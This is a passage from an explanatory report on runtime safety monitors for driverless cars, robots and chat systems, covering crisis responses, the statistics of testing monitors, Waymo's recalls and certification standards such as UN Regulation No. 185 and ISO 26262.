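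Pulling over was meant to bring the car to what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that the term means only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the available condition with the lowest risk. A car at the roadside is less likely to be hit from behind, but this car had already stopped, and moving it added a danger that its software had not taken into account.

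Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. NHTSA's *Investigation PE23018* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the updated car would have stayed where it was. Under the cost rule from the previous section, that is usually the better default after an unexplained collision. If moving a trapped person is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for ten minutes, the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is trapped is below about 0.1%. The rule would favor moving on a railway crossing, where staying still could kill the passengers.

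### Handing over to a person

Koopman argues that if a car has probably just struck a pedestrian and then lost track of her, it should not move without a remote operator's approval. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. One operator had seen the pedestrian on the hood. A handover can help only if the system waits for an answer and waiting is reasonably safe.

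A moving car leaves little time to respond to an alarm. In a crash in Philadelphia, a Ford with partial automation was travelling at 72 mph in a 45-mph zone when its driver failed to respond to stopped vehicles ahead. The NTSB found that the driver was impaired, and had probably stopped paying attention because of phone use and overreliance on the automation. Exponent used a reaction time of two to three seconds for an unexpected hazard at night. At 72 mph, a car travels 64 to 97 m in that time, before the driver brakes.

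Human takeover is therefore a weak fallback in the emergencies that most need one. It suits slower decisions, such as whether a stopped car may move or whether a worrying conversation justifies contacting a relative.

### Responding to a user in distress

The simplest response to an alarm in a chat system is refusal. This suits a request for instructions to make a weapon, because the harm would come from the answer. It is much less suitable for someone in crisis, because withholding an answer does nothing about the crisis. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of guardrails for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to steer can cause a crash. The paper's alternative, described in a later section, learns to take corrective action as well as to detect problems.

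A safer completion answers the harmless part of a request. If a user who has expressed hopelessness asks for the maximum dose of a painkiller, the system might express concern, leave out the figure, ask whether the user is safe now, and suggest a pharmacist or a crisis line. A nurse asking the same question would find this reply irritating, but it would still point them to another source of help. Writing such a reply takes more judgement than refusing, so the system has more opportunities to get it wrong.

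Crisis information is closer to Sha's simple controller. Clinicians can approve a short message in advance, and a fixed text cannot reveal a dangerous detail, however the conversation has gone. Anthropic's banner on Claude.ai works roughly this way. But a fixed message is also generic, and Ramnauth and colleagues warn that generic or badly judged calming advice could intensify a person's distress, and that a reply that misses the urgency may seem dismissive. They present this as a plausible risk and do not measure how often it happens.

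Alerting someone else can bring help that no reply can provide, but the disclosure can't be undone. OpenAI's trusted-contact feature therefore has human reviewers check an alarm before a notice is sent. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the automated monitor flags 1,000 users, of whom 300 are at serious risk, and that reviewers send a notice for 80% of those 300 and 5% of the rest. They would send 240 justified notices and 35 mistaken ones, and miss 60 people at serious risk. Review can thus remove most false alarms and still allow dozens of mistaken disclosures.

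A correct alert can also go to the wrong person. A partner whom the user named a year ago may now be the cause of the distress. Users who fear disclosure may also stop confiding in the system, much as the F-16 pilot expected colleagues to switch off Auto GCAS after one mistake. The service would then lose the signs it needs to detect later crises.

The evidence on how these responses affect people is weak. OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2025 and 2026 that more replies met a written standard, but those grades don't measure whether users called a crisis line, spoke to a friend or came to harm. A developer could count how many people open a link in a banner, but people may open it without getting help, or ignore it when they are already talking to a doctor. Better evidence would require following users who agree to take part and comparing different responses among people with similar levels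 of risk.

### Whether a conversation can come to a safe stop

Hobbs and colleagues explain that many fallbacks rely on a resting state that remains safe without further action, such as that of a parked car. When a vehicle cannot stop, engineers look for a repeating path that also remains safe. An aeroplane can circle at a safe height, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that avoids other objects.

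A chat system has something close to a safe stop when a user deliberately tries to misuse it. If it withholds the instructions for a weapon, it contributes nothing further to making one, though the user may look for them elsewhere.

Distress is different because the danger lies in the user's life and can continue after the conversation ends. Stopping the model leaves the user in that danger and removes a way to help them. The best default available is probably for the system to keep talking and offering human help, while leaving out details of self-harm methods and dropping role-play and any encouragement to rely on it. This resembles putting an aircraft in a holding pattern, but it is less safe because engineers can calculate where an aircraft will be after another circuit, but not what a person will do after reading another message.

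The system also has to decide when to leave this cautious mode. If it returns to normal as soon as the user asks about a recipe, it will repeat the failure that Peart and colleagues found when warning signs were scattered among everyday requests. If it stays cautious for weeks, a user who made one bleak joke will find it tiresome and may leave. Auto GCAS can release the controls once it has calculated that the aircraft will clear the ground, but a chat system has to rely on what the user says, and people in crisis sometimes say they are fine.

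## Collecting failure data and testing the monitor

Engineers need examples of failures to measure how many a monitor misses. A system good enough to release rarely fails, so each improvement to the monitored system makes its monitor harder to test.

### Where the failures come from

| Source | How often failures occur | Who labels them | What limits the supply | How close it is to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
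| Vehicle fleet | Around one injury crash per million miles, or fewer | The company, police, bystanders | Distance driven; the company keeps the recordings | Real, but often from older software |
| Simulator or test track | As often as engineers arrange | The simulator, which stores every object's position | Someone has to think of the scenario | Depends on the images and on how simulated people move |
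| Staged robot trials | 10 to 70% of runs | The person running the trial, or a model that reads the video | Time to reset the scene; danger to people | Close, for the tasks staged |
| Chat logs | About 5 messages in 10,000 show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | Clinicians, trained staff or a language model | Privacy | Real, but the outcome is usually unknown |
| Synthetic conversations | As often as the writer chooses | The writer | Very little | Hard to know without real conversations to compare |

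Crashes that injure someone are rare for Waymo's cars in Phoenix. Up to December 2025, the cars had 0.58 of them per million miles, and 0.01 per million miles that caused a serious injury or a death, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. Crash reports are also a biased sample. When a monitor catches a danger and the car brakes in time, there is no crash to report, so a monitor tested only on crashes would seem to miss nearly everything. A fair test has to include near misses, and usually only the company has recordings of them.

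A simulator can produce failures much faster. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, which would yield about 300 crashes in 100,000 miles and is roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The tests also exposed previously unknown unsafe scenarios. But a weak system fails in ordinary situations that a mature one handles, so a monitor that catches Autoware's failures may not catch the rarer failures of a better system.

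Staged trials suit robots because failures such as dropping a cup do little harm. SAFE's 390 real failures came from such trials, and VLA-TuG's larger published dataset came from simulation. Neither method supplies data on real injuries, and nobody will let a robot repeatedly strike volunteers to collect it, so developers of monitors that protect people have to rely on simulated people, dummies or measured distances.

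A large chat service's logs record plenty of real distress, but they contain some of the most private things people write, and outside researchers rarely see them. The 18 people whose histories DelusionEval used had all already come to harm, and may differ from users whose trouble is just beginning. A log also ends when the user closes the window, so even a clinician with full access can judge whether the last reply was appropriate but usually can't find out what the user did next.

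Synthetic conversations avoid the privacy problem, and their writers know which ones they meant to be unsafe. Developers can generate them from a constitution or write them with support workers, as Peart and colleagues did. Invented users may express distress more clearly than real ones, or in the style of the model that wrote them. A small set of real conversations, used with consent, would help developers check for this. If a monitor caught 95% of synthetic cases but only 70 of 100 real ones, the margin of error on the second figure would be about 9 percentage points, so 100 real cases would be enough to reveal the gap.

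### How many failures a test needs

If a monitor misses a share *p* of failures, the chance that it catches *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of catching 300 in a row is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An engineer who sees no miss in 300 failures can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 0.05 gives the rule of three, *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

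The exposure needed is 300 divided by the failure rate.

| Monitored system | Assumed failure rate | Exposure needed for 300 failures | What that takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 20% of trials | 1,500 trials | 50 hours, at two minutes a trial |
| Chat system | 1 in 100,000 exchanges | 30 million exchanges | 250,000 hours of reading, at 30 seconds each |
| Driverless car | 1 per million miles | 300 million miles | 18 months for Waymo's whole fleet |

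The last figure assumes that Waymo keeps adding 50 million miles a quarter, as it did in the second quarter of 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. If the monitor is meant to prevent serious injuries, and these occur at the Phoenix rate of 0.01 per million miles, the same test takes 30 billion miles, or 150 years at that pace.

These are best cases because they assume no misses. If the monitor misses one failure, the engineer needs about 474 failures for the same 1% bound, and if it misses three, about 775. Tests this large are needed only to show that a monitor almost never misses. Most of the monitors in the earlier sections miss a quarter or more of the failures they are meant to catch, and 100 failures are enough to establish that.

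Like calibration, the rule assumes that the failures are independent and resemble those that will occur in use, so 300 frames of one pedestrian count as little more than one failure. If SAFE's monitor had missed none of the 390 failures, they would be enough for a 1% bound across all 13 tasks. With 30 failures per task, the bound for any single task would be about 10%.

In chat, someone also has to find the 300 unsafe exchanges. Reading a random sample of exchanges the monitor cleared does not save any work. If one exchange in 100,000 is unsafe and the monitor misses 1% of those, it misses one in every 10 million exchanges. By the rule of three, people would have to read 30 million exchanges without finding a miss to rule out a higher rate. A second, more sensitive monitor could select one exchange in 1,000 for people to read, which cuts the work to 30,000 readings, or 250 hours. But people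 would never see the unsafe exchanges that both monitors miss, so the measured miss rate will be too low by an unknown amount.

Software updates limit how much failure data engineers can collect on a single release of a car's software. Waymo used one driving release for 11 weeks in 2025. Even at the fleet's 2026 pace, its cars would cover only about 42 million miles in that time. At one failure per million miles, a monitor that caught all 42 failures could still have a miss rate of up to about 7%. Engineers can combine results from several releases, but they must then argue that the changes between releases did not affect the monitor.

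### What the monitor adds to the whole system

A monitor can catch most of a model's errors and still prevent few accidents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, therefore propose three measures that describe the vehicle or robot as a whole:

- **Safety gain** is the system's safety with the monitor minus its safety without it.
- **Residual hazard** is the safety the system would have if its perception were perfect, minus its safety with the monitor.
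- **Availability cost** is how much of its task the system completes without the monitor, minus how much it completes with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total danger that perception errors cause in the unmonitored system.

Suppose engineers simulate 1,000 car trips, and the pedestrian detector makes an error in 100 of them. The monitor raises an alarm in 90 of those trips and in 45 of the other 900, which gives a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. In 80 of the 100 trips, the error is harmless because the pedestrian is far away or stays on the pavement, but the other 20 would end in a collision without the monitor. The monitor misses eight of these and raises its alarm too late in another eight, so it prevents only four collisions. One of its needless stops also causes a collision from behind.

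| Measure | Result per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|
| Collisions without the monitor | 20 |
| Collisions with the monitor | 17 |
| Safety gain | 3 collisions prevented |
| Residual hazard | 17 collisions remaining |
| Availability cost | 123 trips stopped needlessly |

The 123 needless stops consist of 45 false alarms and 78 alarms for harmless errors. A test that checked alarms against detector errors would count those 78 as successes.

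Guerin and colleagues found a similar contrast in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while the researchers degraded the camera image with smoke, sun flare, sensor faults and other disturbances. Their monitor stopped the car when the image lost contrast or when a detected object appeared too suddenly to be plausible. When the researchers scored the monitor on detector errors, it removed about three-quarters of the hazard and reduced availability by 6.5%. It prevented half of the accidents and reduced the car's availability by 80% when they scored it on what happened to the car.

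That comparison is rough. It used 53 runs of a single scene, so half of the accidents means about four out of eight. A stopped car also never started again, so it lost the rest of the run after one early false alarm. A real car that could move off after a few seconds would lose much less.

Their other example was a drone that has lost its position and needs somewhere to land. The monitor re-examines each possible site in a sharper image and rejects any that includes a road or a building. It removed about 80% of the hazard when scored site by site, but only about a third when scored on where the drone came down. A false alarm can be dangerous here, because a drone with no approved site left stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

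These results apply only to the perception model and conditions in the test. Guerin and colleagues warn that the same monitoring method may perform differently with another model or in another setting. They doubt that a test independent of the model and setting is realistic for safety-critical systems. An engineer who adopts an existing monitor can reuse the three definitions but has to measure the values again.

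Simulators make it easier to test a monitor because engineers can run the same scene with and without it. Nobody can repeat a conversation with a person in distress, so a chat service would have to rely on the kind of follow-up study described in the previous section.

### A fault that arrived with an update

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how a company can find a failure that its tests did not reveal. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Waymo's cars have features that keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

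| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release widely |
| 22 September | Field monitoring picks up what later proves to be the first known case |
| 25 September | A Waymo car receives the first of 12 citations linked to the fault |
| October | Engineers studying a rise in such events find the cause |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent fix |
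| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all 3,067 vehicles |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

Waymo's monitoring picked up a case within days of the wide deployment, but it took another eight weeks for every car to get the fix. Outsiders noticed the problem too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists media reports as the reason for opening the investigation. The Austin school district documented 19 cases and asked Waymo to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. NHTSA then asked the company whether it had done so.

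Counting how often the cars calculated that they were blocking a school bus, before and after each release, might have exposed the fault before a car passed a bus. Naveed and colleagues explain that engineers often track changes in a model's inputs or predictions as indirect signs of trouble. The buses had not changed, so checking the camera images would probably have found nothing, but the cars had started to calculate that they were blocking buses in situations where they previously had not reached that result.

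It is less clear whether the fix worked. Austin had reported 20 incidents and Atlanta six by 5 December 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Austin's 20th citation came after Waymo said it had repaired the software. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the August release, so some of the incidents may have had other causes.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one such case. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

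In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. The lack of citations is fairly good evidence of improvement, because at the autumn 2025 rate the fleet would have received about 30 between April and early November, excluding the summer holidays. But a citation requires someone to see the car and report it, so the number could also fall because people stopped reporting. A better measure would be the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally,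 which Waymo could calculate from its own recordings.

Independent checking was possible because the failures happened in public. The bus in the January case carried cameras that film passing vehicles, and the school district had its own reasons to count those vehicles. A chat system's failures are usually visible only to the user and the company, so if its monitor misses a user in crisis, outsiders are unlikely to have a record of it.

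### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's cars also drove into closed freeway lanes, and the problem returned after a software fix and tighter operating limits. Waymo described the first cases in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 11 and 19 April, six cars in Phoenix passed signs for closed ramps and entered planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put operational measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the zones, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

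Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to avoid planned construction zones and made more remote help available.

Since 1 October, Waymo cars have entered closed freeway lanes another 11 times, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a Reuters story about Waymo's latest filing with NHTSA. On 6 November, Waymo tightened its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Such limits depend on knowing where the closures are, which is easier for planned roadworks than for cones a crew has just put out.

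California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame on 5 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo dated what may be the same event to 9 November. If it is the same event, one of the dates is wrong, and if the department's date is right, the cars entered before the new limits applied. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department nevertheless said the November incidents occurred despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective action that followed the events of May. Waymo then suspended freeway service in other states too. On 20 November, it was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving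 cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 latest cases, but this is weak evidence that such cases are harmless. If each case had a 24% chance of a collision, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11 cases. Some of those collisions would hit construction workers.

### Incidents and the crash record

Waymo's overall crash record is much better than these recalls might suggest. Over its cars' first 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over that distance. The difference is 55 crashes, which implies that Waymo's cars had about three and human drivers would have had about 58. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give a separate figure for deaths.

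These are the company's own figures, but an outside study also found a lower crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, studied about 50 million miles of driverless travel. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers', according to Clubic.

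The crash record and the recalls mostly measure different things. Waymo compares crashes on surface streets, which leaves out the closed freeway lanes. It knew of no collision from the school-bus fault, so that fault did not affect the crash rate. A company that watched only its crash rate would not have learned of either problem until someone was hurt. In Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), Koopman warns that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures. In the same article, David Harkey, the institute's president, says current data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

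Incident counts can also mislead. Accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, while its crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents with autonomous vehicles by the miles they drove in California and gets an average of 1.67 per million miles. The count rose slightly over time and the rate fell slightly, but neither trend was distinguishable from chance. The rate is also imperfect because it includes some incidents from outside California but only miles driven within the state.

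When mileage data is missing, researchers can compare types of crash instead, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for driverless cars and human drivers. If one type makes up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes, then, relative to human drivers, the cars avoid that type better than they avoid crashes in general. The method covers every company that files crash reports, but it can't show whether any company's cars crash less often than human drivers do.

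Failures per mile is the wrong measure for school buses and closed lanes, because a car may drive a million miles at night without encountering a school bus. To judge whether a remedy worked, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses and closed lanes Waymo's cars encountered before and after it, and how often they responded correctly.

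## Meeting certification and legal requirements

Before selling a car or an industrial robot, a manufacturer may have to convince an outside authority that the product is safe. A monitor helps most if it earns certification credit, meaning the authority accepts less evidence about another part of the system because of the monitor. A manufacturer can usually add a monitor without asking for credit, but to get credit it has to show how often the monitor fails and that the monitor does not fail at the same time as the system it monitors.

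### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves. Countries voted on the same requirements under two treaties with different members. The two votes produced UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

The proposed UN rules for automated driving contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), the rules rely more on a safety case, a safety management system and monitoring after release. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the safety case as central to the early 2026 draft. In it, the manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.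 The draft states that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but sets no numerical limits and prescribes no technology.

A separate runtime monitor is therefore optional, and any credit for one depends on the safety case. Suppose a carmaker uses simulations and track tests to argue that a lidar monitor will catch 99% of the pedestrians its camera network misses. After release, it examines 200 cases in which the network missed a pedestrian and finds that the monitor also missed the pedestrian in six. If the 99% figure were right, about two misses would be expected, and six or more would occur less than 2% of the time. The carmaker would have to correct the safety case and probably the monitor.

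A summary of the adopted rules by the law firm Bennett Jones, published on Mondaq, describes the other main duties:

- **Management system.** The manufacturer must run an audited system for managing safety over the vehicle's whole life. This also affects its suppliers and software developers.
- **Reporting.** It must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operational design domain all count as reportable events.
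- **Data recording.** The vehicle must store data about how its driving system behaved. A correction to the draft proposed in April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it.
- **No learning on the road.** The rules assume that the software does not change its own driving behaviour by learning in the vehicle. The manufacturer can still retrain it and send out an update.

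The recording duty helps investigators with events that trigger a recording. A missed detection may not trigger one, for example when a car fails to detect a pedestrian but doesn't hit them. To count such misses, a manufacturer also has to search ordinary driving data.

The limit on learning probably affects monitors too. If an alarm made a car brake, and the car adjusted its own alarm threshold after every trip, its driving behaviour would change without an update. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, which keeps learning after deployment, would be hard to use in a car under these rules.

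### When the UN rules take effect

Regulation No. 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 parties object, according to a treaty notice from the United Nations (2026). The notice is dated 30 July 2026 and gives countries six months to object. It would take 13 objections to stop the regulation, and the parties that took part in the June vote supported it unanimously. Reports gave different dates for the rules' entry into force. UN News (2026) expected it in roughly one month, while an official quoted in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) expected January 2027.

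Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has no legal force for manufacturers in a country until that country puts at least part of it into law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that the forum establishes such a regulation by vote, and each country then decides how much of it to adopt. Transport Canada has consulted on using No. 26 for a Canadian standard. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

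The two treaties correspond to two systems of approval. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, and under Regulation No. 185 other participating countries will recognise that approval. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which do not explicitly address driverless systems, according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Individual states decide whether driverless vehicles may operate, so California could bar Waymo from its freeways without a federal decision. China has written its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs says will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027.

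### Standards behind a vehicle's safety case

A carmaker can draw on several voluntary standards to build its safety case. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could prevent the harm. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, and D requires the strictest development process. A driverless car tends to get high ratings because it has no driver to prevent the harm.

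ISO 26262 also offers the clearest credit for a monitor. Engineers may divide a level D requirement between two components, for example by developing a monitor to level D and the main controller under ordinary quality management. They can do this only if the components are sufficiently independent, meaning that no single fault disables both and a fault in one cannot spread to the other.

A neural network that misses a pedestrian may be working exactly as built, with no malfunction for ISO 26262 to address. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when the intended function is inadequate for the situation or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) links the standard directly to out-of-distribution inputs and rare situations. Most of the perception monitors described earlier therefore fall under ISO 21448. It has no equivalent of the A-to-D levels,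 so it has no fixed rule for relaxing requirements elsewhere when a monitor is added.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, sets out what a safety case should cover and requires an independent assessment of it. Manufacturers also have to define safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the case has stopped being true. The lidar monitor's miss rate would be a suitable one. A good assessment means the argument is complete and well supported, but UL 4600 sets no required crash rate. ISO/TS 5083:2025, a newer specification for automated driving, also covers the period after release. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses this specification to build a cycle in which field monitoring leads to new requirements, new tests and an updated safety case.

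### Robots and the performance level of a safety function

The main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has one part for the robot and another for the complete installation around it. The 2025 edition incorporated the separation and contact-force rules of ISO/TS 15066. The standard treats stopping for a person as a safety function and requires every component involved, from the sensor to the brakes, to meet a set level of reliability.

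Engineers express that reliability as a performance level from a to e, defined in ISO 13849-1. Level d, a common requirement for robots near people, permits less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Manufacturers can buy laser scanners that independent bodies have certified to this level.

A learned detector is likely to fail far more often than that figure allows. Suppose workers approach a robot ten times an hour and a camera network misses one approach in 1,000. The safety function then fails every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times too often. To reach level d, the network would have to miss fewer than one approach in 10 million. To show this, by the rule of three, engineers would need to observe 30 million approaches without a miss. The comparison is rough because the limit in ISO 13849-1 applies to random hardware faults, while the standard controls design mistakes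 through the development process. A network's misses fit neither category well, since no hardware has failed and reviewers can't trace the miss to a faulty line of code.

Designers can still use such a network without counting it towards the safety requirement if it only adds caution. A certified scanner stops the robot at the required distance, and the network slows it earlier when it recognises a person. If the network fails, the scanner still stops the robot. Bricher and Müller instead saved time by letting the robot keep working when the network found no person nearby. A network that permits motion in this way performs the safety function itself, so it has to meet the required level.

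The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, explicitly covers learned safety components. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a government, must assess any safety component that uses machine learning and has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The regulation therefore allows for components that keep learning, unlike the UN driving rules. Manufacturers may argue that a network with fixed weights does not evolve and so falls outside the assessment requirement.

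The EU's AI Act, as first adopted, also classed a learned safety component as high-risk if machinery law required an outside assessment of it. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risk, keep logs and arrange human oversight, among other duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). A robot maker therefore has to satisfy the Machinery Regulation well before any high-risk duties under the AI Act could apply.

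### Conversational systems

A chat system is not normally high-risk under the AI Act, but other parts of the Act apply to it. Providers may not use manipulative techniques, or exploit someone's age or disability, in ways that cause significant harm. They must also make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which lists input and output filtering among its example safeguards but does not specify how accurate the filters must be.

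American state laws deal with distress more directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, bars operators from offering a companion chatbot unless they have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Under the protocol, operators must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. A similar New York law took effect in November 2025. Operators have to detect these users before they can refer them, so the laws in effect require a runtime monitor for a named harm, which the UN rules for cars never do.

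Neither state requires anyone to test that monitor before release. From July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but this count is a poor measure of accuracy. Suppose two services each have a million users, of whom 1,500 express suicidal thoughts. One service's monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of other users, producing 1,849 referrals. The other's detects only 50% and wrongly flags 0.11%, producing 1,848. The state would receive almost identical counts, although the first monitor missed 150 people and the second missed 750. SB 243 lets injured users sue, so a court may examine a monitor after it has failed.

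Developers have also written their own frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger safeguards when a model might seriously help someone build a weapon. Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, with classifiers as a central part. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar purpose. Another California law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. Developers still choose the tests and thresholds, and mostly judge for themselves whether a monitor is good enough.

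The table shows what each of these rules certifies.

| Rule or standard | Does it certify anything? | Credit for a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Yes: an authority approves the vehicle type | Only through the safety case |
| Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | No, until a country adopts it | Depends on national law |
| ISO 26262 | Independent bodies issue voluntary certificates | Yes, if the monitor is independent |
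| ISO 21448 | No approval of its own; it supports the safety case | No fixed amount |
| UL 4600 | An assessor judges the safety case, not the crash rate | Only through the safety case |
| ISO 10218 and ISO 13849-1 | Manufacturers or independent bodies confirm that the robot conforms | Yes, if the whole safety function reaches its performance level |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Yes: a notified body assesses self-evolving safety components | As part of the machine's conformity |
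| AI Act duties for ordinary chat systems | No | None |
| SB 243 and New York's law | No | None |
| Developers' own frameworks | No: the developer judges itself | Whatever the developer decides |

### A verified monitor around an unverified controller

Aviation makes the strictest use of certification credit. ASTM F3269, a standard practice first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft, describes how to fly with a complex function that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks that function, and a switch passes control to a simpler recovery function when needed, as in the Simplex architecture. An applicant can offer the practice to an aviation authority as a way of meeting the authority's rules, but ASTM International does not certify aircraft itself.

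The argument for certification credit has three premises: the monitor detects every command that would take the aircraft out of the region from which it can recover, the switch always works in time, and the recovery function can restore safety from anywhere in that region. If these hold, the aircraft stays safe whatever the complex controller commands, so nobody needs to verify the controller against this hazard. Engineers instead verify the monitor, the switch and the recovery function, which are small enough to verify thoroughly.

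Bev Littlewood and John Rushby expressed this reasoning mathematically in a 2012 paper on two-channel systems. Suppose a controller fails on one demand in 1,000, and assessors put the chance that a simple, verified monitor contains any flaw at 1%. The probability that both fail on a given demand is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. Engineers usually can't multiply two components' failure rates, because a situation that causes one to fail may also cause the other to fail. The multiplication works here because a monitor without flaws is right in every situation, including those where the controller fails.

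That step doesn't work for a learned monitor, which is known to fail sometimes. The chance that it has a flaw is therefore 100%, and the bound goes back to one in 1,000, no better than the controller alone. The monitor may still catch most of the controller's failures, but engineers have to show this by measuring how often it misses them. As the previous section explained, such failures are scarce in a system good enough to release.

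Shared sensors can do even more damage to the argument. If a share *β* of the controller's failures come from a sensor that the monitor also relies on, and the monitor misses all of those and a share *m* of the rest, its total miss rate is

*β* + (1 − *β*)*m*

Take a controller that produces one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, and let *β* be 10% wherever the two share a sensor.

| Monitor | Share of dangerous commands missed | Average time between uncaught commands |
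|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 hours |
| Verified, with its own sensors; *m* is one in a million | 0.0001% | 1 billion hours |
| Learned, with its own sensors; *m* is 1% | 1% | 100,000 hours |
| Verified, sharing a sensor | 10% | 10,000 hours |
| Learned, sharing a sensor | 10.9% | About 9,200 hours |

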